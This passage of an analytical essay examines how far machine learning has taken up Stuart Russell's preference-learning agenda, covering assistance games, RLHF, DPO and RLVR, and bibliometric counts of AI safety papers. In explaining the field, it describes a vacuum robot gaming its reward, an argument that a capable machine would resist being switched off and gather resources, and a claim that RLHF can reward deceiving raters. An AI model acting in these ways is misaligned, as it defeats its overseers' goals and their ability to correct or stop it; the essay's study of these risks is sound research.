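# How far machine learning has taken up preference learning and AI safety: the evidence from publications and surveys

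## What it would mean for AI research to move away from fixed objectives

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get better at a task by training on data. Training needs a measure of success, such as winning a game, labeling a picture correctly or finding the shortest route, and for most of the field's history designers wrote it down in advance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since the 2010s that this practice grows dangerous as machines become more capable, and that researchers should instead build machines that learn what people want. In slides for a January 2017 talk, Russell (2017) proposed to "reorient the general thrust of AI research".

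Companies now routinely train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers, which is a form of preference learning. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, has since become a research field of its own. It is unclear whether this is the change Russell asked for, because researchers can use preference learning without accepting the original reasons for it, or accept those reasons and still work on something else.

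### The standard model and its flaw

Russell sets out his case at length in *Human Compatible* (2019) and more briefly in *If We Succeed* (2022). In what he calls the "standard model", people supply an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and a measure to minimize, such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In both cases the objective is fixed. People specify it completely beforehand, and the machine's design doesn't allow for the possibility that they got it wrong.

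The trouble comes from what the objective leaves out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Suppose the robot earns one point per gram and the floor holds 100 grams. Cleaning once earns 100 points. If the robot then tips the dirt out and cleans it up again nine times, it earns 1,000 points in total, and the floor ends up no cleaner. The reward omits what people care about, which is a floor that stays clean. A weak learner might never find this trick, so the flaw in the objective shows only once the machine is good enough to exploit it.

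Russell worries more about machines far more capable than this one. He argues that people have very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. A highly capable machine with an incomplete objective would have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, because it could not achieve its objective if someone switched it off. The argument does not assume that the machine is malicious or conscious. Russell does allow, in a passage that the site AI and Faith quotes, that the standard model works if the objective is guaranteed to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine.

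Stuart Russell's alternative to fixed objectives rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

Russell accepts that uncertainty about the goal changes nothing when no further evidence can arrive, since a machine can average over the possible goals and maximise the average, which is a fixed objective again. When more evidence can arrive, the uncertainty can matter. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person. The average is +1, so the robot acts. If it waits instead, and the person, who knows the true value, switches it off in the bad case, the outcomes are +10 and 0, which average +5. The robot therefore does better by letting the person control the switch. Russell used this off-switch argument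 in slides from 2020. It assumes that the person presses the switch at the right times and that the robot is not already certain of the action's value.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published the formal version of the proposal, the assistance game, in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, encodes what the human cares about. The human observes θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both act and receive the same reward R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state of the world, h the human's action and r the robot's. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell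 explained that the players share a goal and differ mainly in what information they have about it.

When a human and a robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. The 2016 paper gives an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person slightly prefers staples, with θ = 0.49. If the person ignores the robot and makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. A robot that starts with every θ equally likely, and assumes the person was only maximising immediate value, then estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the immediate value drops to 1.00, but the robot infers that the two items matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 from the robot's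 output. Older methods of inferring goals from behaviour assume that people act as well as they can for themselves, so they don't account for this kind of teaching.

One serious objection to the framework is that it assumes people know what they want. Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as an intern at Russell's centre in Berkeley in 2017, tried to relax that assumption, since nobody knows whether they like durian before tasting it. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan (2026) judges that assistance games never gained much traction. He thinks they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

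The difficulty is partly computational. The robot has to keep track of many possible goals and plan under all of them, and it needs a realistic model of how people respond to what it does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier studies used around ten or fewer possible goals in small grid worlds. Their own assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, and learns from corrections as it goes. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that it beats current practice, because the team did not run a full version of the standard method for training chatbots, which did not fit the game well.

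Work on the theory continues too. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the two players take turns and the human can work out what the robot currently believes. Basic algorithmic questions were still open ten years after this research programme began.

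### RLHF, DPO and RLVR

The industry adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has built several such systems, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, was trained with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts in the second step and another 31,000 prompts in the third.

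Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in a paper posted in May 2023, uses the same sort of comparisons but no separate reward model. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as a reference point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. The result of the check is the reward. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in autumn 2024, and he now counts RLVR among the primary areas of innovation in the later stages of training. This matters for Russell's proposal because a programmed check is a fixed objective in the old sense. Russell's exception may cover some of these cases, since a sum has a right answer, but it covers fewer as the tasks grow to include things that a test suite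 cannot fully specify.

RLHF is harder to place. Its objective comes from human judgements rather than from a reward written by hand, but once developers have fitted the reward model, they usually train the system to maximise its scores. They may refit the reward model between rounds of training, and in the early Atari experiments that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, it kept learning while the agent trained. The finished chatbot, however, has no explicit set of hypotheses about what its user wants. In an assistance game, the machine learns about a person's preferences while acting on their behalf, and Russell treats this flow of preference information at "run-time" as the main difference between his model and the standard one.

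Defenders of RLHF can reply that a user's messages are information about preferences, and that a chatbot does adapt to them. Practitioners also know that the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. The usual training objective is E[r] − β·KL, the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is there because, past some point, answers that score higher stop being better. This reflects a kind of doubt about the objective, but the developers hold that doubt and build it in as a single constant, β. In an assistance game, the machine would weigh possible goals against each other and ask when they conflict. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages asking, because it rewards single answers that raters like, and that it can encourage deception, because a fooled rater gives the same high score as a satisfied one. In an assistance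 game the reward depends on the human's actual preferences, θ, so fooling the human does not increase it.

Chan describes the outcome as a "much cruder form" of what he and his colleagues had proposed, with no human acting alongside the machine and no explicit treatment of uncertainty about preferences. That seems right. The field has moved a long way from fixed objectives if RLHF counts as such a move, but hardly at all if the machine must remain uncertain about preferences.

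### What "alignment" and "safety" can mean

Researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three different aims. It can mean that a system does what its user intends. It can also mean that the system behaves according to good values, which sometimes requires refusing the user. A model that competently writes malware on request is aligned in the first sense but not the second. Finally, it can mean that a powerful system will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal, which is the problem that concerns Russell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used "value alignment" to mean that a robot's actions should serve what people value. They added that the robot should not take on human desires as its own, so a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself.

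In work on language models, "alignment" also has a much narrower meaning. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, which Lambert quotes, treats it as teaching a model which style and format to use with people. A search for "alignment" returns that paper alongside work on losing control of superhuman machines.

"Safety" can refer narrowly to loss of control over advanced AI, or more broadly to problems that include misuse (such as cybercrime and disinformation), bias, autonomous weapons and offensive or harmful chatbot answers. In his 2022 essay, Russell acknowledges many of these broader concerns but sets them aside to focus on control. The number of safety papers in the broad sense can therefore rise quickly without any increase in work on control.

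### Four kinds of uptake

Uptake here means adoption by researchers outside the community that first promoted an idea. It comes in four kinds, each with its own evidence.

Vocabulary is the easiest kind of uptake to measure, because researchers can search titles and abstracts for words like "alignment" or "human preferences". But word choice also depends on fashion. Chan recalls that the early papers on assistance games said "robot" partly because some academics in the mid-2010s strongly disliked the term "AI". A keyword search for "AI alignment" would miss work that was directly about it.

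Uptake of technique means training systems on comparisons or choices, or building machines that remain uncertain about the goal. The evidence includes counts of papers that use RLHF, DPO or assistance games, and developers' accounts of how they trained their models. It matters which technique one counts, for the reasons above.

A third kind is uptake of the motive, where authors present their work as a way of preventing harm. Human readers or a classifier (a program that sorts papers into categories) can search abstracts and introductions for this framing, but it shows only what authors chose to say in public. In 2017, Russell listed several bad reasons for ignoring AI risk, including the advice not to mention it because doing so might hurt funding. An author who took that advice would look indifferent in the data. Where funders favour safety, the data would instead overstate authors' concern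 about it.

Belief means whether researchers accept Russell's argument, and papers are a poor guide to it. Surveys and interviews are better, and in one recurring survey, AI researchers respond directly to a version of the argument. Even so, a researcher can accept some parts of the argument and not others. For example, someone might agree that fixed objectives are dangerous in very capable machines, but doubt that such machines will arrive soon and think assistance games are a dead end.

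In practice, each of these kinds of uptake can occur without the others. *LIMA* has the vocabulary but not the technique, since its model was trained on a small set of example answers, without comparisons. Chatbot developers often use preference tuning without the safety motive. Lambert writes that since late 2023 it has been part of the "table stakes" for releasing a good model, and he describes much of its effect in terms of style, warmth and format. A paper on how to trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions may have a safety motive but involve no preference learning. And a researcher who finds Russell entirely convincing may spend the working week on RLVR for code, because that is the job. Readers could not learn of the belief from that researcher's publications, or of the work from a survey answer.

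## Counts of safety papers across the whole scientific literature

Estimates of the number of AI safety papers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The high estimate comes from the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its newest release, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. For the same years, *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) found 445 in Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed literature.

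Nobody can read every paper in a database of millions. To count safety papers, researchers can instead search for phrases such as "AI safety", group papers by their citations to each other and pick out the groups that look relevant, or label a few thousand papers by hand and train a classifier to imitate the labels. With any of these methods, they first have to decide what counts as safety, and that decision affects the total at least as much as the method does.

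### Keyword searches

Azmi and colleagues ran a simple search of Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. After cleaning the results, they had 608 documents, dated from 1995 to 20 June 2025. Only 14 appeared before 2017. The yearly count then rose from 10 in 2017 to 47 in 2021 and 198 in 2024, and about 82% of all the documents date from 2021 or later.

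This is good evidence that the phrase has spread, but much weaker evidence about the work itself, since the search misses papers that use other words. The study also doesn't compare its counts with the growth of AI research as a whole. The numbers are small enough for one person to distort them. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford as the most productive institution, with 25 papers each, and Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, has 25 papers on his own. At one point, Azmi and colleagues describe their 608 documents as the "most cited" results. If they left out less-cited papers, the study undercounts recent years, since new papers have had little time to gather citations.

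Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched more broadly, using 13 queries on topics including explainability, robustness, fairness and value alignment. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled in Scopus were relevant. In January 2020 they ran the same queries in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. The number of papers had risen sharply since 2015, and the largest part of the growth came from work on making AI systems interpretable or explainable. Value alignment was also growing strongly but was still a small topic. Reward hacking (as with the vacuum robot that tips its dirt back out) and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a machine) were only starting to appear, although these are the problems closest to Russell's argument.

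The 90% figure applies only to false hits in Scopus. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed, and some queries were restrictive. The query for value alignment, for instance, also required the words "artificial" and "ethics", so it would miss a technical paper that never mentioned ethics. No query covered human feedback or learning a reward from behaviour, so the study can't show whether preference learning was growing. The results also included a lot of ordinary applied machine learning. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, was a keyword in 929 papers.

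The first stage of the two-stage method in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is far looser than this. A paper passes it if its title or abstract contains any one of a list of words that includes "control", "testing" and "evaluation". Most machine learning papers evaluate something, so a count based on the first stage alone would include much of the field.

### Citation clusters

CSET's Map of Science sorts the research literature into clusters by citation, since papers on the same problem tend to cite each other even when they use different words. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for work on robustness (keeping AI systems working under unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (explaining what happens inside them), and reward learning (having a system learn its objective instead of receiving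 it from its designers). Reward learning is the closest of the three to Russell's proposal.

Toner and Acharya first listed phrases for each area. The phrases for reward learning included "inverse reinforcement learning" (working out a reward function from observed behaviour), "human feedback" and "corrigibility". They then looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the phrases and at least half were about AI, and found 42. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers in total.

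| Area | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster | Growth | Main producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 79–96% | Almost no papers before 2014, very fast growth from about 2017 | United States, with China growing rapidly |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 79–86% | Fast growth in the late 2010s | United States, European Union close behind, China well behind |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 56–81% | Steady output in the early 2010s, then substantial but slower growth than the other two | United States, European Union, then China |

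The authors suggest that European privacy law may explain part of the pattern in interpretability. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 meant that companies might have to explain automated decisions, which would have given European researchers a reason to work on explanations. In reward learning, European output was fairly flat in the last years of the data, while Chinese output grew significantly between 2015 and 2019.

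The reward-learning figures need the most care. The largest of the three clusters, with 2,252 papers, is mostly about robots that learn from demonstrations. In much of this work, the robot copies what a person does without forming a richer model of what the person wants. Toner and Acharya included this cluster but call the decision borderline. The second cluster, with 1,352 papers, is closer to preference learning because it contains inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback. The third has 435 papers on various ways for people to teach robots. In the study's main text, an estimated 81% of the second cluster and 62% of the third are relevant, but the appendix gives 56% and 59%. Depending on which set is right, the three clusters contain roughly 2,500 to 2,900 relevant papers, before allowing for a sampling error of about ten percentage points in each estimate.

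Even the relevant papers mostly don't seem to be motivated by concern about safety. Toner and Acharya knew of individual researchers with that motive, but judged that much of the work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They conclude that reward learning fits "AI safety" less well than the other two areas do. This reading is supported by the most-cited works, which are a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, from 2004 and 2000. Russell co-wrote the 2000 paper more than a decade before he began to argue that the whole field should change direction. A good part of this literature therefore can't be a response to that argument, though some of it responds to his earlier technical work.

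Toner and Acharya found the explicit arguments about AI risk in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, whose most-cited works included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their total counted only clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI, so they left this one out and described it in an appendix. At least up to about 2020, then, the people who cited arguments about AI risk and the people who built robots that learn from humans were largely writing in different literatures.

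The study also warns that work on reward learning with deep neural networks might sit inside a large cluster on deep reinforcement learning in general, which it would not have counted. That would be a serious gap for anyone interested in RLHF, since the 2017 Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues were this kind of work. CSET also rebuilt the map in August 2021, before the study came out. The eight clusters no longer exist in their original form, so other researchers can only look up the closest match to each.

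The 15,197 papers are about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the AI clusters. Reward learning alone accounts for 0.2%. Toner and Acharya's "less than 1 percent" is a rough figure, because they looked at only three areas and don't claim to have found all the papers in them. It also covers the years before chatbots made preference tuning routine.

### A trained classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tried to count everything that might reasonably be called AI safety research. Its *How we define AI safety tools* describes this as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real-world conditions. The definition covers value alignment, reward specification, explainability, bias, robustness to noisy data, testing, monitoring, and systems that work well alongside people, so a method for removing gender bias from a hiring program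 counts. Research agendas don't count, and papers on public policy or papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to, so an essay that calls on the field to abandon fixed objectives might well be excluded.

To apply the definition, the staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles, describes how they built the classifier. They wrote 83 rules of thumb for recognising safety papers, 69 of which looked for keywords, text patterns or dates. They used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, including 15,000 they had not read, and trained a simple statistical model on the labels. The classifier therefore has some of the weaknesses of keyword search, though it can combine many clues and the staff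 could check it against human judgement.

The human judgements were not very consistent. When other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would be due to chance. If each reader marked 30% of articles as safety, for example, they would agree on 58% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be only about 0.4. A program trained to imitate such judgements cannot separate safety articles from others much more reliably than the readers did.

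On the hand-marked articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, so about 27 in every 100 articles it flagged were not safety research. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 in every 100 that were. At these rates, a count of 45,000 would include about 12,000 articles that don't belong and omit about 8,000 that do, for a corrected total of about 41,000. The true precision may be lower because the team picked its test articles partly from safety-related venues, and false positives make up a larger share of flagged articles in a literature where safety papers are rarer.

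The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that 45,000 AI safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023. It reports that yearly output grew by 312% over that period, with an especially large jump in 2023, but that safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, growth of 315% and the same 2% share.

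The unchanged 2% is a rounded average over six years, and safety's share rose during that time. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* reports about 1.2 million AI articles published between 2017 and 2022, with yearly output growing by 121%. Safety output multiplied by about 4.2 and all AI output by about 2.2, so safety's share nearly doubled. The newest release also suggests a rise. The observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million for 2019 to 2024. The 56,000 safety articles would then be a little under 3%. The same calculation for 2017 to 2022 gives 2.5%, so the rise between editions is modest, and revisions to the data could account for some of it.

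Those revisions clearly affect the figures for countries. American authors appear on 40% of the safety articles in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the newest. Much of this fall is more likely to come from ETO's October 2025 changes to its data sources and its method for matching authors to institutions than from a real decline. Thirty percent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, compared with 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The total should have risen, because the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024 and ETO's own table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The Chinese share is 12% in all three editions, even though Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024.

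Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported from ETO's older data that safety accounted for 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 and 1% of those by Chinese authors. But ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, and it has lost access to some Chinese sources, so Chinese researchers may be doing more than this suggests. Its counts also exclude work that companies don't publish. Data for the most recent two years may be incomplete too, which would lower the growth figures more than the shares, since late-arriving papers are missing from both the safety count and the total count of AI papers.

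The breadth of ETO's definition is a bigger problem than any of these gaps for judging whether researchers have taken up Russell's proposal. In 2024, ETO's staff listed data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as notable clusters within safety research. None of the five requires giving up fixed objectives. Russell's university, Berkeley, has 412 articles in the newest data, less than 1% of the total. Safety research in ETO's sense has clearly spread far beyond his circle, but most of it may owe nothing to him. The share of AI research concerned with controlling very capable machines must be well below the headline figure. Anyone who wants a narrower count can start from the labels ETO has released for the open database OpenAlex. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for that dataset describes them.

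Safety's share of AI research also depends on how many papers count as AI, and researchers disagree about that too. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports a Scopus search with 203 keywords that found 5.2 million AI publications since 2000. The most common terms include "image processing" and "genetic algorithm", so the count includes a lot of engineering and applied science whose authors have little reason to think about the goals of advanced AI. Including these papers makes safety look smaller than it is among people who develop new machine learning methods. Safety's share has grown much more at major conferences, where *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts it at 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025.

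## Counts of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences

People who develop new machine learning methods publish much of their most prominent work at annual conferences. Among the best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The share of papers about safety at these conferences is a better guide to what the designers of new AI systems care about than the share in the whole scientific literature. The conferences also publish complete lists of accepted papers, so the total number of papers is known.

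In two counts from 2026, language models classified every accepted paper. In both, safety papers made up well under 1% of the total in 2020 and about 6% in 2025.

### The yearly figures

An online tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. "Safety" here means work on misalignment and on the most capable systems. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in that class.

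The other count comes from *Whose Safety?*, which mainly examines how safety research treats racial harm but first had to identify the safety papers. It classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, taken from the same three conferences and seven others: AAAI, another general AI conference; ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which cover language processing; and FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which cover ethics and society. It found 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1%.

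| Year | Accepted, three conferences (tracker) | Safety papers | Share | Accepted, ten conferences | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 8,302 | 126 for 2021 and 2022 together | 0.7% for both years |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8,633 | (see 2021) | (see 2021) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
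| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

The share of safety papers grew slowly until 2023. It then rose by about two and a half percentage points in one year, and has risen by about two points a year since. Most of the papers in the 2024 proceedings were written in 2023 and early 2024, within a year and a half of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT.

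The 2026 share leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. This probably makes little difference, because the tracker's creators found similar shares at all three conferences. If the share is still rising, adding NeurIPS is more likely to raise the 2026 figure than lower it, because its papers are submitted last. The count of safety papers is also incomplete, but the 999 from two conferences already exceed the 744 from all three in 2025.

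In the larger set of conferences, safety also overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. This lead is small enough that slightly different classification rules could reverse it. The lead is much larger at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. In the larger set, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 318 in 2020, while their share stayed between about 5% and 7%.

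### Growth in papers and growth in share

Reported growth in safety research can differ widely even with the same data, depending on whether it is measured by the number of safety papers or by their share of all accepted papers. In the tracker, the number of safety papers rose about 83-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of papers accepted at the three conferences rose 4.5-fold, from 2,701 to 12,249, and the share on safety rose 18-fold, from 0.33% to 6.07%. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted only about 41 safety papers in 2025.

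The 18-fold figure is the better measure of a change in researchers' priorities, but it depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the share grew only ninefold. Starting from 2020 has a similar effect, with the tracker's share rising 8.6-fold by 2025. *Whose Safety?* shows a 13-fold rise over the same five years because its starting share is 0.5% instead of 0.7%.

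The two counts are much closer when growth is measured in percentage points rather than multiples. Between 2020 and 2025, the tracker's share rose by 5.4 points and the share at the ten conferences rose by 5.9. Percentage points also avoid dividing by the 2020 share, which is tiny and uncertain.

A change in how reviewers judge papers could also alter the share of accepted papers that are about safety. The tracker's creators report that the conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout the period, which rules out a general change in selectivity. But reviewers may have grown friendlier to safety papers in particular, and checking that would require a count of rejected papers by topic.

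### How a paper comes to count as safety

The tracker's creators had a language model classify each paper once. They revised its instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and they published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper so that readers can dispute individual labels. They give no error rate. The model also scored how central safety was to each safety paper on a seven-point scale, but the creators did not try to score relevance to existential risk. They write that language models were poor at that task and that even human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

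*Whose Safety?* uses a two-stage method. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read all 69,290 titles and abstracts and put each paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. The authors told the model to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure, because they could remove a wrongly included paper later but would never see a wrongly excluded one. This stage kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

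In the second stage, a later version of the same model read the abstracts of those 8,374 papers with much longer instructions, about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It rated how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to the paper's other goals, and 3 for the main goal. Dropping the papers rated 1 left about 69% of the safety papers and 81% of the ethics papers.

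With this rating, the count measures declared motive more than technique. A paper that trains a chatbot on human comparisons would count only if the model rated alignment or another safety concern as at least as important to the paper as its other aims. The count still matches motive only loosely, because the classification rules treat any research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason as safety research, even if it studies a toy model. Some people do such research simply out of curiosity about how neural networks work.

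### Checking the labels

*Whose Safety?* tested its labels by giving samples of the papers to Gemma 4 26B, a model from a different family, with the same instructions. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper after the first stage for 98% of papers, a figure weighted to match the full set, and Cohen's kappa was 0.89, which is high.

Even with 98% agreement, the error could still be large because safety papers are rare. The remaining 2% of the full set is about 1,400 papers, and the first stage kept only 3,172 as safety. One of the authors read the 30 sampled papers on which the models disagreed and sided with Gemma on 18. In all 18, the DeepSeek model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, such as one about "bias" in the statistical sense. The instructions encouraged this kind of mistake, and the second stage is meant to correct it.

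The second stage is harder to judge. For 85% of papers, the two models agreed on whether the paper's concern was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance, a high rate because most papers pass. The models achieved 13 of the remaining 28 percentage points, which gives the kappa of 0.46.

The paper notes that kappa can fall sharply when one answer is much more common than the other, and it also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.79. Neither measure shows whether the models were right, which matters more than the choice between them. The human review provides some evidence on this. On the 34 papers in the sample where the models disagreed about the rating, the author who did the review sided with the DeepSeek model 29 times. This is reassuring about the study's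 labels, although the reviewer had helped write the definitions.

Nobody reviewed papers on which the two models agreed, so the study can't detect mistakes that both models make. For safety, the second-stage comparison rests mainly on a random sample of 100 papers, and the study reports a single kappa for safety and ethics combined. The models also ran at a setting that can give the same paper different labels on different runs, and the study doesn't report how often this happened.

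### Small errors and rare papers

Even a very accurate classifier can distort the growth of a small field. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of safety papers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 99.5% of all other papers (its specificity). If *p* is the true share of safety papers, the share it reports is

0.90 × *p* + 0.005 × (1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical early year, 50 of 10,000 papers (0.5%) are about safety. The classifier finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,950, which is about 50 papers. It therefore reports about 95 safety papers, or 0.95% of the total, and more than half of them are mistakes.

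If 600 of 10,000 papers (6%) in a later year are about safety, the classifier finds 540 of them and wrongly flags about 47 others, giving a share of 5.9%. This is almost exactly right, but the earlier estimate was nearly double the true share, so safety's share appears to grow about sixfold when it has really grown 12-fold.

The two stages of *Whose Safety?* are a real example of this. According to its appendix, the share of safety papers after the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. *Whose Safety?* takes this roughly constant gap as a sign that the upward trend isn't an artefact of its generous first stage, which is right for the trend in percentage points. But the two shares grew by different multiples. If the final share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, the first-stage share must have risen only three- to fourfold,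 from between 2% and 2.5% to around 8%.

The 13-fold figure therefore depends on the second stage, where the models agreed least, and on a large rise in the share of papers that passed it. The same figures imply that about a fifth or a quarter of the papers kept as safety in the first stage passed the second in 2020, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. The authors conclude that safety research became more committed as it grew. That may be so, but a model applying a 2026 view of safety research might also miss the safety motive in older abstracts.

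In the worked example, the error rates stay the same from year to year, and constant errors make growth look smaller than it was. Real error rates can change in ways that exaggerate growth. Words such as "harmful" and "alignment" are now common in papers about chatbots, so a model might wrongly flag more ordinary papers in 2025 than in 2020. It might also miss early papers that used a different vocabulary, such as work on assistance games, which often referred to "robots".

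These problems are unlikely to explain most of the rise. The tracker flagged 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, the model wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3% of papers that year. If the true share of safety papers had not grown, the model would have had to wrongly flag more than one in 20 ordinary papers to reach 6.1% in 2025. Gemma's labels differed from the DeepSeek model's on far fewer papers than that, so nearly all of these mistakes would have to be shared by both models.

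### How independent the two counts are

The two counts give shares within 0.3 percentage points of each other for 2023, 2024 and 2025. This agreement would be strong evidence if the studies were independent, but they overlap in most important respects.

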